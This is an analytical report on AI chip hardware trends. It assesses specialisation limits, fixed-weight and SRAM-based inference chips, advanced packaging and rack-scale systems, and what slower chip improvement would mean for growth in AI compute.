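Some signs suggest that the returns to specialisation are running out. In *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025) attribute much of the progress across many kinds of AI chips to the same few techniques: more parallel units, more reuse of data, fewer bits, skipped zeros, and computing in or near memory. Fuchs and Wentzlaff saw a similar convergence in video decoders. Of these techniques, adding units depends most on transistors. Research chips in 2016 and 2017 had 168 and 256 multiply-and-add units, chips from Samsung and Tesla had about 10,000 by 2019 and 2020, and some recent designs have hundreds of thousands.

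The returns to specialisation also seem to be shrinking for Nvidia's matrix units. From the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, 16-bit speed rose 7.9-fold. Epoch's trend in transistor counts would account for a 3.3-fold rise, which leaves a further gain of up to 2.4-fold, some of it due to higher power. From the H100 to the B200, which uses nearly the same node, speed per die rose by 11 per cent.

John Hennessy, the Stanford computer architect, said in a January 2026 talk that the first decade of domain-specific chips was nearly over and that designers had largely used up the easy gains. According to his slides, control circuits take up 30 per cent of a typical CPU core but only 2 per cent of Google's second TPU, which leaves little overhead to remove. He thinks progress can continue, but expects it to require new algorithms, models, architectures and manufacturing technology together.

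Reducing data movement could still save energy. Verhelst and colleagues calculate the energy of an operation as the energy of the arithmetic plus, for each level of memory, the energy per byte divided by the operations per byte. In their worked example, arithmetic takes 0.5 picojoules per operation and external memory takes 100 picojoules per byte. At 100 operations per byte, external memory would use 1 picojoule per operation, twice as much as the arithmetic. Eliminating the arithmetic energy would then save at most a third of the total, and halving the memory traffic would save about as much.

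In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, without giving a date. Such a gain may be possible, since one of Nvidia's research chips, made on a 5-nanometre process, does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about nine times as many as a GB300 at its peak.

Much of the ninefold difference, though, comes from conditions that a product couldn't match. Half of the research chip's inputs were zeros, its area was only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached that efficiency at 0.46 volts, where it is very slow. If it ran at 152 MHz, the bottom of its range, matching a GB300's speed would take four or five times as much silicon. A full-sized GPU also has to power its external memory and its links to other chips.

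Other forecasts are more optimistic. In April 2026, David Patterson and Google's Jeff Dean hosted a dinner for computer architects and AI researchers. According to Computer Architecture Today (2026), the participants conjectured that system and hardware optimisation, including specialisation, would bring a 50-fold gain in five years, which means more than doubling every year. Epoch's fastest trend for speed per chip, 60 per cent a year, would give a gain of about tenfold over the same period. The participants expected AI to make specialised chips quicker and cheaper to design, but the published account gives no calculation for the 50-fold figure.

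Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, also argues that large gains remain. He works at Nvidia and helped design Galileo, the simulated 12-nanometre chip that outperformed an A100. Because new manufacturing nodes bring smaller gains, he calls architecture the "primary — and perhaps only" remaining source of improvement. Even a simple processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings that each have ten possible values has about 10^36 possible designs, while a company seriously considers perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different ones per generation.

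A huge number of possible designs doesn't mean many of them are much better. His more persuasive evidence is a gain the whole industry missed for years. Reading a prompt and writing an answer have different bottlenecks, but manufacturers kept selling one chip for both jobs. Using different hardware for each could raise throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times. Few chip designers were thinking about chatbots when Fuchs and Wentzlaff published their study in 2019. A field stays immature as long as its computation keeps changing, and AI's has changed a great deal since then.

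Dally likewise said in Singapore that Nvidia now gets more of its gains from architecture than from manufacturing, according to the NUS School of Computing. That can be true even while the returns to architecture are shrinking. If manufacturing improves efficiency by only 10 to 14 per cent a year, even a modest gain from architecture would be larger.

### When narrower circuits stop paying

More specialisation can also make a chip slower overall, because circuits for one task take resources from everything else. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, models the choice. A designer gives a share x of the chip's resources to specialised circuits, which are R times as efficient as programmable ones. A share S of the work has to stay on the programmable part. Relative to a fully programmable chip:

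running time = (1 − S) ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × x) + S ÷ (1 − x)

Suppose the specialised circuits are ten times as efficient as the programmable ones and can do half of the work. The best choice is to give them a sixth of the chip, which cuts the running time by 20 per cent, a speedup of only 1.25. If they can do just a tenth of the work, it is best to leave them out. In general, they are worth including only if R, their efficiency relative to the programmable circuits, is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − S), where S is the share of the work that has to stay programmable. If that share is 95 per cent, they must be more than 20 times as efficient.

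Lu argues that S is large and growing in AI, because the work that benefits most from extra computing power is also the work whose methods keep changing. But Lu doesn't measure S for any real system, and the argument depends heavily on what counts as programmable. Lu counts tensor hardware as programmable because so many models now use it. The argument is therefore against building circuits for a single algorithm, and it has little bearing on matrix units.

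The model also assumes that specialised and programmable circuits compete for the same scarce resource. For years they mostly didn't compete for area, because dark silicon left room for specialised circuits that were idle most of the time. Slower growth in density makes that idle area more expensive.

Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, model the next eight nodes, from 3 nanometres to one they call A1.8. To keep delivering gains like those of the past, chips would need at least 78 times as much area by the last of these nodes, or about 1.7 times as much at each node, and would cost at least 117 times as much to make. Yu and Wentzlaff suggest somewhat less specialisation, with reconfigurable circuits that several tasks can share. This would help most on chips that combine many separate accelerators, such as those in phones. An AI chip that keeps its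 matrix units busy has much less idle area to save.

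## Could a chip built for a single kind of model do far better?

In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas unveiled a chip with the weights of one language model built into its circuits. By Taalas's own measurements, the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, eight or nine times as fast as its fastest competitor on the same model. Specialisation could therefore still make chips much faster, long after the first TPU. It is harder to show that such chips make tokens much cheaper, and the more specialised a chip is, the more its owner loses when models change.

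### Only transformers

The smallest step beyond a TPU is a chip that runs any transformer but nothing else. Its designer knows the order of the steps in advance, so the chip can omit most control circuits and use the area for multipliers. In June 2024, the American startup Etched announced such a chip, Sohu, and said that eight of them would produce over 500,000 tokens per second with Llama 70B, which has 70 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, each chip would have to do at least 8,750 trillion operations per second, 1.75 times the GB300's 8-bit peak.

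More multipliers could supply that speed, but they would draw more power. Removing instructions would save little energy, because recent GPUs use little on them. During decode, a transformer-only chip with ordinary HBM would wait for memory as a GPU does. Peake lists no transformer-only chip among the designs that have won real deployment, which are GPUs, systolic arrays such as the TPU, and the Cerebras and Groq chips.

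Research chips for phones and robots have much higher published efficiency figures than GPUs. A team at National Taiwan University built a transformer-only chip on an old 40-nanometre process that peaks at 99.2 trillion operations per joule, and a successor that reaches 157 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *台大團隊開發高能效學習晶片 可助生成式AI地端應用發展*. A GB300 peaks at 10.7 trillion in 4 bits. The first chip's figure isn't comparable with a GPU's, because the chip reaches it partly by skipping links between tokens that it identifies as unimportant and by using approximate arithmetic.

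A transformer-only chip gives up support for any model that departs from the standard transformer design. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, for example, already replace most of their attention layers with a different mechanism called Mamba, which a chip wired for attention might run badly or not at all.

### One model, fixed in the circuit

Taalas's HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B. It stores the model's weights in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets permanently through the chip's wiring, so it never fetches them from outside. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says a single transistor can store four bits and do the associated multiplication. The chip also has a small amount of SRAM for the KV cache and for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

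| Hardware | Where the weights are | Tokens per second for one user, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | HBM | about 230 |
| Groq | SRAM | about 600 |
| Cerebras | SRAM | 1,900–2,000 |
| Taalas HC1 | fixed in the circuit | about 17,000 |

Taalas measured its own chip and Nvidia's, while the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Groq's and Cerebras's. Even at full memory bandwidth, a B300 would be far slower than Taalas's chip. It would have to read about 4.5 gigabytes of 4-bit weights for each token, which limits it to about 1,800 tokens per second for one user unless it uses speculative decoding.

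HC1 sacrifices some accuracy for this. Its weights take 3 or 6 bits each, and Bajic concedes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the model's quality is lower than the GPU version's. The next generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

Bajic also says the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as existing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. Whether each token also takes a tenth of the energy depends on how many users the rival hardware serves at once. HC1 draws 200 to 250 watts, or 12 to 15 millijoules per token if 17,000 tokens per second is its total output. Taalas tested it with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. In such conversations Llama's KV cache averages about 0.2 gigabytes per user at 16 bits, so a B300 serving a thousand users could produce at most about 37,000 tokens per second, at 37 millijoules each. Storing the cache at 8 bits would cut the energy to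 about 18 millijoules per token. HC1 could therefore produce as little as 1.2 to 3 times as many tokens per joule as a fully loaded GPU. Real GPUs fall short of these limits, which would widen HC1's lead, and HC1 is made on an older 6-nanometre process. But with a thousand users, the B300 would give each one only about 40 tokens per second.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for Taalas, puts HC1 at $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged for the same model in February. The HC1 figure may be a cost rather than a price. Running at full load for a year, HC1 would produce about 540 billion tokens, worth around $4,000 at $0.0075 per million.

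Larger models need many chips, because HC1 holds only 8 billion weights and, at 815 square millimetres, is already nearly the largest die that manufacturing equipment can print. Wccftech reports 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, on 30 chips. The Kaitchup describes that result as a simulation and gives a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens. Each chip would have to hold about 22 billion weights, almost three times as many as HC1. Each would also hold different weights, so Taalas would have to produce 30 versions of the chip.

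Mixture-of-experts models make this worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth of its 550 billion weights for each token. A fixed-weight system would need circuits for all of them, and nine-tenths of those circuits would be idle for any one user's token. A GPU keeps the unused weights in HBM, which is much denser than SRAM and separate from its arithmetic units.

Developers can use HC1 through a public chatbot and a trial service, but Taalas calls it a technology demonstrator. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy the company and combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The purchase closed in November for up to $2.9 billion, about half of it conditional, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD has not named a product or a date.

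### Weights in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras also avoid reading weights from HBM, but their chips remain programmable. They load the weights into SRAM beside the arithmetic units, so an operator can change the model with software. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. According to Willison (2024), the chip has 57 times the area of an H100 and 44 gigabytes of memory. Groq's first chip was an ordinary size and held about 0.23 gigabytes.

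The next table divides the size of the weights by each chip's memory to get the number of chips needed to hold them. This number doesn't include memory for KV caches, so real systems need more chips.

| Model | Weights | Cerebras wafers | First-generation Groq chips | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, 16 bits | 16 GB | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits | 140 GB | 4 | 609 | 1 |
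| 1 trillion weights, 4.5 bits | 563 GB | 13 | 2,446 | 2 |
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 23 | 4,348 | 4 |

Two B300s contain four large dies, while thirteen wafers have the area of about 740 such dies. At roughly $15,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer, the silicon for the thirteen wafers alone would cost $195,000, against about $1,000 for the four GPU dies, although the GPUs also need HBM. New nodes won't close this gap soon, because SRAM density is growing slowly.

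For that money the operator gets enormous bandwidth, which matters most when each user wants tokens quickly but matters less for cost. As SemiAnalysis notes, the cost of a token depends largely on the total work a chip does, and GPU operators can raise that total by batching users. An SRAM system can batch users too, but its extra bandwidth is then worth less, and the users' KV caches take up scarce memory that the weights also need. The cache for one 128,000-token conversation with the small Qwen model discussed earlier would fill a third of a wafer's memory.

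Many customers will pay for speed. Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026), an investor's analysis, reports that a 10,000-token request to the model Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service (about 1,800 tokens per second against 61). Much of the difference may come from how many users the developer's service puts in a batch. Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI, and Nvidia took over Groq's team and technology in a $20 billion deal.

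### Euclyd's 4.1 picojoules

Euclyd, a Dutch startup, aims to make a highly efficient chip that can run any model. Engineers Online's *Euclyd krijgt eerste programmeerbare AI-processor binnen tien weken aan de praat* (2026) reports that a complete language model was running on several of Euclyd's first chips ten weeks after they arrived from Samsung. The chips, made on an 8-nanometre process, use 4.1 picojoules for each multiply-and-add, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). Euclyd expects that figure to fall below 1 picojoule at 2 nanometres.

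The announcement doesn't give a number format for the 4.1 picojoules, but Euclyd's plans suggest 16 bits. Its future rack will draw 125 kilowatts and hold 32 packages, each doing about 8,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That works out to 0.98 picojoules per multiply-and-add, close to the 2-nanometre forecast. The GPU figures below are rated power divided by peak speed.

| Picojoules per multiply-and-add | 16 bits | 4 bits |
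|---|---|---|
| Euclyd, 8 nm, measured | 4.1 (if 16-bit) | |
| A100, 7 nm | 1.6 | |
| B200 | 0.9 | |
| GB300 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Rubin, 1,800 W | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Euclyd rack, projected | 0.98 | 0.24 |

If the format is 16 bits, Euclyd's chip uses 2.6 times as much energy per operation as an A100 from 2020 and 4.5 times as much as a B200. If it is 8 or 4 bits, the comparison is worse for Euclyd.

However, GPUs rarely run at their peak in decode. When a B300 served sixteen long conversations with the Qwen model, it used 347 millijoules per token, or about 96 picojoules per multiply-and-add. If Euclyd's figure of 4.1 picojoules covers everything the chip does when running a similar model, including memory, the chip is about 23 times more energy-efficient. If the figure covers only the arithmetic units, the chip has no demonstrated advantage.

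IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* (2026) says that Euclyd's separate claim of a hundredfold advantage comes from modelling how its planned rack would run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and that Euclyd has not validated it at commercial scale. The rack is projected to produce 7.68 million tokens per second, using 16 millijoules per token. Maverick uses 17 billion weights per token, so the rack would be running at about a quarter of its 4-bit peak. A GB300 at a quarter of its peak would use about 13 millijoules per token, not counting the rest of its rack. For Euclyd's rack to use a hundredth of the GPU's energy per token, the GPU would have to run at 0.2 per cent of its peak. GPUs serving few users with long conversations do run that slowly, but operators who care about cost avoid it. Euclyd plans early deliveries in 2027 and 2028 and full production in 2028.

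### When the model changes

According to Lu's *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, specialised circuits need to be more efficient when more of the work has to stay programmable. The paper also gives a reason to expect narrow hardware to lose ground over time. Its efficiency advantage is relative to programmable hardware, so the advantage shrinks as programmable hardware improves. Software also keeps cutting the cost per token on existing chips, through better number formats, smaller KV caches and models that skip more of their weights, but a circuit built for an earlier method benefits little from these changes.

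Graphics chips went through the same change. Programmable circuits replaced their fixed circuits for lighting and texture as developers found better ways to draw. According to Lu, the TPU avoided this because Google designed it for matrix arithmetic in general rather than for one particular network.

A fixed chip's lead could shrink as GPUs and their software improve. Nvidia's programmers made existing A100s up to 2.5 times faster at training in two and a half years, or 44 per cent a year, and performance per dollar has grown about 32 per cent a year. If GPUs kept gaining at both rates and a fixed chip gained nothing, a tenfold lead would last about three and a half years. This estimate is rough because some software improvements would help the fixed chip too.

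A fixed-weight chip can become obsolete much sooner, because users may want a better model even if the old one runs cheaply. Llama 3.1 was a year and a half old when HC1 appeared. In Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, the analyst Manoj Chandra Jha argues that buyers should treat the chip and the model as one short-lived asset. Taalas can switch to a new model by changing two of the chip's metal layers, but this doesn't help a customer who owns the old chip.

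A simple calculation shows how much the useful life matters:

cost per year = (unit price + design cost ÷ units sold) ÷ useful life + electricity per year

Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, lasts four years and uses $600 of electricity a year, which comes to $8,100 a year. A custom chip uses the same electricity and costs $15,000 before its design, because its buyer avoids most of Nvidia's margin. The design costs $300 million. These are illustrative figures, not estimates for any real chip. To match the GPU's cost per unit of work, the custom chip must do this many times as much work:

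| Units sold | Four-year life | Two-year life | One-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5× | 2.9× | 5.6× |
| 100,000 | 0.6× | 1.2× | 2.3× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5× | 1.0× | 2.0× |

A chip that sells 100,000 units and lasts four years could be slower than the GPU and still save money. If it lasts only one year, it has to be more than twice as fast as the GPU to save money. Selling ten times as many then does little to help, because the buyer still has to replace $15,000 of hardware every year.

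"Work" in this table means total output, so HC1's speed for one user doesn't count as a ninefold or seventyfold speedup. HC1 can compete on cost only if it is very cheap to make. Taalas spent only $30 million on its first product, which would add $3,000 to the cost of each card if spread over 10,000 cards.

### Designing chips faster

Narrow chips are more likely to be worth building if they become cheaper and quicker to design. In the example, halving the design cost would lower the required speedup from 5.6 to 3.8 times for 10,000 short-lived chips, but only from 2.3 to 2.1 times for 100,000.

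Saving design time may be worth more, because GPUs keep improving while a rival chip is being designed. At their long-run rate, GPUs double their performance per dollar in two and a half years, so a chip that takes that long to design must be twice as good per dollar as the GPUs available at the start just to match those available at the end. If the design takes nine months, GPUs gain only 23 per cent in that time.

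OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in nine months, compared with the usual two to three years, according to Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency*. In one place, Hart counts the nine months from the first design code to the first chips, but in another only to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Making the first chips normally takes some months more. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Hart writes that AI models wrote more than half of the core, but also that more than half of the core was in XLS, a hardware design language that people can write too.

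Jalapeño shows that a company new to chipmaking can produce a competitive chip quickly with an experienced partner such as Broadcom, but not how much slower the same team would have been without AI. The chip also did not reach users within nine months. First silicon arrived in May 2026, but OpenAI will make most of its first large batch in late 2027.

Newer nodes make chips harder to design. A14 has 3.6 times as many design rules as N5, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026). TSMC now offers a kit that gives AI agents the information they need to lay out chips on its processes. Some of its customers want to cut development time from 18 months to 12.

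AI may also help find better designs. Sankaralingam's *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* describes a test on 95 recent conference papers, each of which proposed a new hardware mechanism. One AI model read the first three pages of each paper and wrote down the problem without the solution. A second proposed five solutions, and a third compared them with the full paper. The third model judged 471 of the 475 proposals viable. Of those, 232 matched the published mechanism and 239 used a different one. Each proposal took 10 to 20 minutes.

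That is good evidence that AI can generate sensible ideas for a well-defined hardware problem, but weak evidence that the ideas would make better chips, since another AI model graded them and nobody built the designs. The opening pages of a paper can also hint at its solution, though people checked the problem statements for leaks. Sankaralingam thinks choosing the right problem is now the scarce skill.

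GPU designers can use the same tools, so faster design doesn't favour narrow chips in every respect. It helps narrow chips most clearly by shortening the wait between a new model's release and a chip built for it. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into hardware. The chip would then have ten months of useful life if users move to a new model every year, or four months if they move every six months.

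## Can larger packages and racks replace smaller transistors?

Larger packages can keep making "a chip" faster for years, but mostly by using more silicon and electricity. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the peak performance of the company's 2016 P100, but only about 36 times the peak performance per watt. Larger packages and racks improve computing per dollar mainly when they cut the time chips spend waiting for data.

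### Getting round the reticle limit

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer through a mask called a reticle. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which is the largest die the machine can print. Nvidia had almost reached this limit by 2020. The A100's die is 826 square millimetres and the H100's is 814 (Readly, 2024), so Nvidia could have made the H100's die at most about 5 per cent larger.

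TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 with two near-reticle-sized dies side by side and eight HBM stacks, connected by small silicon bridges. The link between the dies carries 10 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, and software treats the pair as one GPU.

TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The dies and memory sit on an interposer, a shared layer of fine wiring whose size TSMC measures in reticles. The table combines plans from TSMC (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

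| Year | Size, reticles | Area, mm² | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 | 12 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 | 12 |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | 20 |
| 2029 | over 14 | over 12,000 | 24 |
| 2029, wafer-sized (SoW-X) | 40 | 34,000 | 64 |

An increase in package area from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years is growth of 60 per cent a year, while logic density has grown about 11 per cent a year since N5. Memory takes up much of the area, so the 14-reticle package has room for only about ten large compute dies.

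Designers can also stack dies. In the older method, both dies face the same way, and signals pass through the lower one in relatively wide vertical wires. In the newer method, the wired sides of the two dies face each other and bond directly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* reports that this raises the number of connections per square millimetre from 1,500 to 14,000 and cuts the energy needed to move each bit. TSMC plans to narrow the connection spacing from 6 to 4.5 micrometres by 2029, which would fit 1.8 times as many connections into the same area.

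Cerebras keeps the wafer whole. It runs wires across the gaps between exposures, and spare cores replace defective ones. TSMC's SoW-X is also the size of a wafer, but it combines separate dies with HBM. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) estimates that it could hold 4 terabytes of memory, about 14 times as much as a GB300.

### From the P100 to the GB300

The P100 figures below come from Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) and describe the plug-in card, whose speed gives the 200-fold gain that Epoch AI reports. Using the faster NVLink version would reduce the gain to 177-fold. Nvidia doesn't publish Blackwell's die size, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 800 square millimetres per die.

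| | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total die area, mm² | 610 | about 1,600 | 2.6 |
| Transistors, billion | 15.3 | 208 | 13.6 |
| Rated power, watts | 250 | 1,400 | 5.6 |
| Fastest number format | 16-bit | 4-bit | |
| Peak in that format, trillion operations per second | 18.7 | 15,000 | 800 |
| Peak, trillion bit-operations per second | 299 | 60,000 | 200 |
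| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 732 | 8,000 | 11 |
| Price, in 2025 dollars | | | 5.5 |

Dividing each gain by the increase in power, area or price gives:

| Gain from P100 to GB300 | Per package | Per watt | Per mm² | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations per second | 200× | 36× | 77× | 37× |
| 16-bit operations per second | 134× | 24× | 51× | 24× |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations per second | 9× | 1.6× | 3.4× | 1.6× |
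| Memory bandwidth | 11× | 2× | 4× | 2× |

The 200-fold gain is the product of a 5.6-fold increase in power and a 36-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, the extra power accounts for about a third of the total gain. The extra silicon accounts for a factor of 2.6, but that overlaps with the increase in power, because more silicon draws more power. The rest of the increase in power comes from each square millimetre drawing about twice as much as before. Price rose almost exactly as much as power, so the gains per watt and per dollar are nearly the same.

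Part of the 36-fold gain in efficiency came from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. That brought a fourfold gain that can't be repeated. Excluding it, efficiency rose about ninefold in nine years, or 28 per cent a year.

Nvidia also reduced the speed of some other kinds of arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 1.4 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the newer chip, less than a third of the P100's 4.7 trillion. The table probably understates the 32-bit gain per watt, since a GB300 doing only 32-bit arithmetic might not draw its full 1,400 watts.

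TSMC also expects more of its gains to come from adding silicon than from shrinking transistors. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expects a top package in 2029 to have 48 times as many compute transistors as one from 2024. Denser nodes account for a factor of 4, and using 24 dies instead of 2 accounts for the other factor of 12. The 2024 package in this comparison uses N7 dies, which were already old technology that year. Blackwell's node is about 1.8 times as dense as N7, so the increase from Blackwell would be about 27-fold.

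TSMC's projected 34-fold gain in memory bandwidth would come more from faster HBM stacks than from additional ones. The 2029 package would have three times as many stacks, so each would have to be about 11 times as fast.

### Racks that work as one machine

The largest models need more memory than one package has. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPU packages with fast links so that they can share a model. Each GPU can send 0.9 terabytes per second over these links while receiving at the same rate. (Nvidia quotes the sum, 1.8, as SemiAnalysis points out.) A network card for traffic between racks carries about 0.1 terabytes per second each way.

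The next table shows Nvidia's plans. Rack power is the rated power of the GPUs alone, without processors, switches or cooling. For the Rubin Ultra power figures, each die is assumed to draw as much power as a Rubin die.

| | Dies per package | HBM per package | Power per package | Packages per rack | GPU power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2 | 288 GB | 1,400 W | 72 | 101 kW |
| Rubin, 2026 | 2 | 288 GB | 1,800–2,300 W | 72 | 130–166 kW |
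| Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack, planned for 2027 | 4 | 1 TB | 3,600–4,600 W | 144 | 520–660 kW |

Rubin racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Shilov, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, expects the Kyber rack to be at least four times as fast as a Rubin rack, because it has twice as many packages with twice as many dies in each. Four times the silicon would therefore explain the whole gain. (In 2025 Nvidia described the same rack as having 576 GPUs, because it was counting dies.)

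Nvidia plans to follow Rubin Ultra in 2028 with Feynman, which will have stacked dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that optical links will let 576 or 1,152 Feynman packages work as one system. Eight of today's racks hold 576 packages, and eight Kyber racks hold 1,152.

Rubin Ultra and Kyber have both run into manufacturing problems. Wccftech reports that low yields and warping have led Nvidia to put two dies in each Rubin Ultra package instead of four, and to pair the packages on a board. Total performance should stay the same, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design*. If so, the larger package was not needed for speed. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that the rack is late because the large circuit board connecting its trays is hard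 to make. Nvidia says its plans are intact (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

### Heat, yield and supply

A 14-reticle package with ten compute dies would give off 9 to 12 kilowatts from an area slightly larger than a CD if each die and its share of the memory drew as much power as in Rubin. Tom's Hardware expects such packages to need unusual cold plates or immersion in liquid. Stacking one compute die on another would roughly double the heat per square millimetre. The bottom die may overheat and the top die may not get enough power, so many designers use the bottom die for memory. Hardwareluxx's *Feynman mit GPU-Stacking, C-HBM4 und Rosa-CPU* notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will cool its stacked GPUs.

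Getting electricity into the rack is difficult too. At 50 volts, a 600-kilowatt rack would need 12,000 amps and very thick copper to carry them. Kyber's design uses 800 volts, which reduces the current to 750 amps.

Defects make large dies expensive, because one flaw can ruin a whole die. XPU.pub estimates that if 45 per cent of Blackwell's dies worked, splitting each die into two smaller ones would raise the yield to 64 per cent. Packaging smaller dies together can therefore save silicon, but when a package fails its final test, the manufacturer loses every die and memory stack in it.

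If each part had a 1 per cent chance of ruining its package, 90 per cent of Blackwell's ten-part packages would work. Only 74 per cent of 14-reticle packages, with 30 parts each, would work, and each failure would waste three times as many parts. But TrendForce reports that TSMC's yields for the 5.5-reticle package are above 98 per cent, which suggests that yield is manageable at today's sizes.

Supply is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. When packaging capacity is fixed, doubling the size of each package roughly halves the number that TSMC can make. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow more than 80 per cent a year through 2027, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026).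 Very large packages also fit badly on round wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer has less than six times the area of a 14-reticle interposer, and much of the edge is wasted. TSMC is developing a version of its packaging that uses rectangular panels, but TweakTown doesn't expect mass production before late 2028.

Twice the silicon also costs about twice as much to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts HBM at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and the two logic dies at less than 15 per cent of the total. All three costs would roughly double in a package with twice as many dies and memory stacks. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 per cent between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

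Prices don't have to follow production costs exactly. Epoch's ratings imply that in 2025 buyers paid only about 1.4 times as much for a GB200, which has two dies, as for an H100. Such savings reduce Nvidia's margin. Observer reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter as Rubin shipments grow.

### What faster links save

Larger systems can still improve speed per dollar if they let chips waste less time. Suppose 72 GB300s run a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights and serve enough users that each step needs all the experts. At 4.5 bits each, the weights take up 563 gigabytes.

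If the GPUs work as nine groups of eight, each group needs its own copy of the weights and takes 8.8 milliseconds to read it. If all 72 work together, they need only one copy and can read it for all users in 1 millisecond. Sharing one copy also frees 4.5 terabytes for KV caches, although reading the caches takes as long as it does with nine groups.

The GPUs then have to exchange data, because the experts a token needs are on different GPUs. If each GPU sent a gigabyte per step, the transfer would take 1.1 milliseconds over the rack's links. Over a network card at 0.1 terabytes per second, it would take 10 milliseconds, which is more than the time saved by sharing the weights. A bigger machine is therefore more efficient only if its links are fast enough.

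Measurements support this. In the SemiAnalysis test of GB300 and GB200 racks, work per dollar rose much more than peak speed per dollar, partly because the GB300 rack has more memory. NVIDIA says its GB300 rack has five times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper systems, the generation that includes the H100. The chips' peak speed per watt rose 3.8-fold, counting 4-bit operations on the GB300 and 8-bit ones on the H100. That leaves a factor of about 1.3 for better links, memory and software.

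Links can also use less energy. TSMC says that moving optical transmitters from the circuit board into the package makes them twice as power-efficient and cuts their delay to a tenth.

These savings are limited because better links can only recover time and energy that the system now wastes. If GPUs spend 30 per cent of their time waiting for one another, perfect links would make them 1.4 times as fast.

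## What would slower chip progress do to the growth of AI compute?

AI compute grows because buyers spend more on chips and because each dollar buys a faster chip:

compute bought per year = spending × price-performance

Annual growth in compute purchases is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. If spending doubles each year and price-performance grows 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, purchases of compute grow 2 × 1.49 = 2.98-fold a year and rise a thousandfold in 6.3 years. If chips stopped improving and spending still doubled every year, the same rise would take 10 years.

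| Chip improvement per year | Chip gain over five years | Years to 1,000× if spending doubles yearly | If spending grows 63% a year | If spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 7.3× | 6.3 | 7.8 | 17 |
| 30% | 3.7× | 7.2 | 9.2 | 26 |
| 16% | 2.1× | 8.2 | 10.8 | 47 |
| None | 1× | 10.0 | 14.1 | never |

A rate of 30 per cent is close to the trend since the early 2010s. A rate of 16 per cent is close to the gain in work per joule from TSMC's new nodes, so it roughly corresponds to a future in which designers have no large gains left to find.

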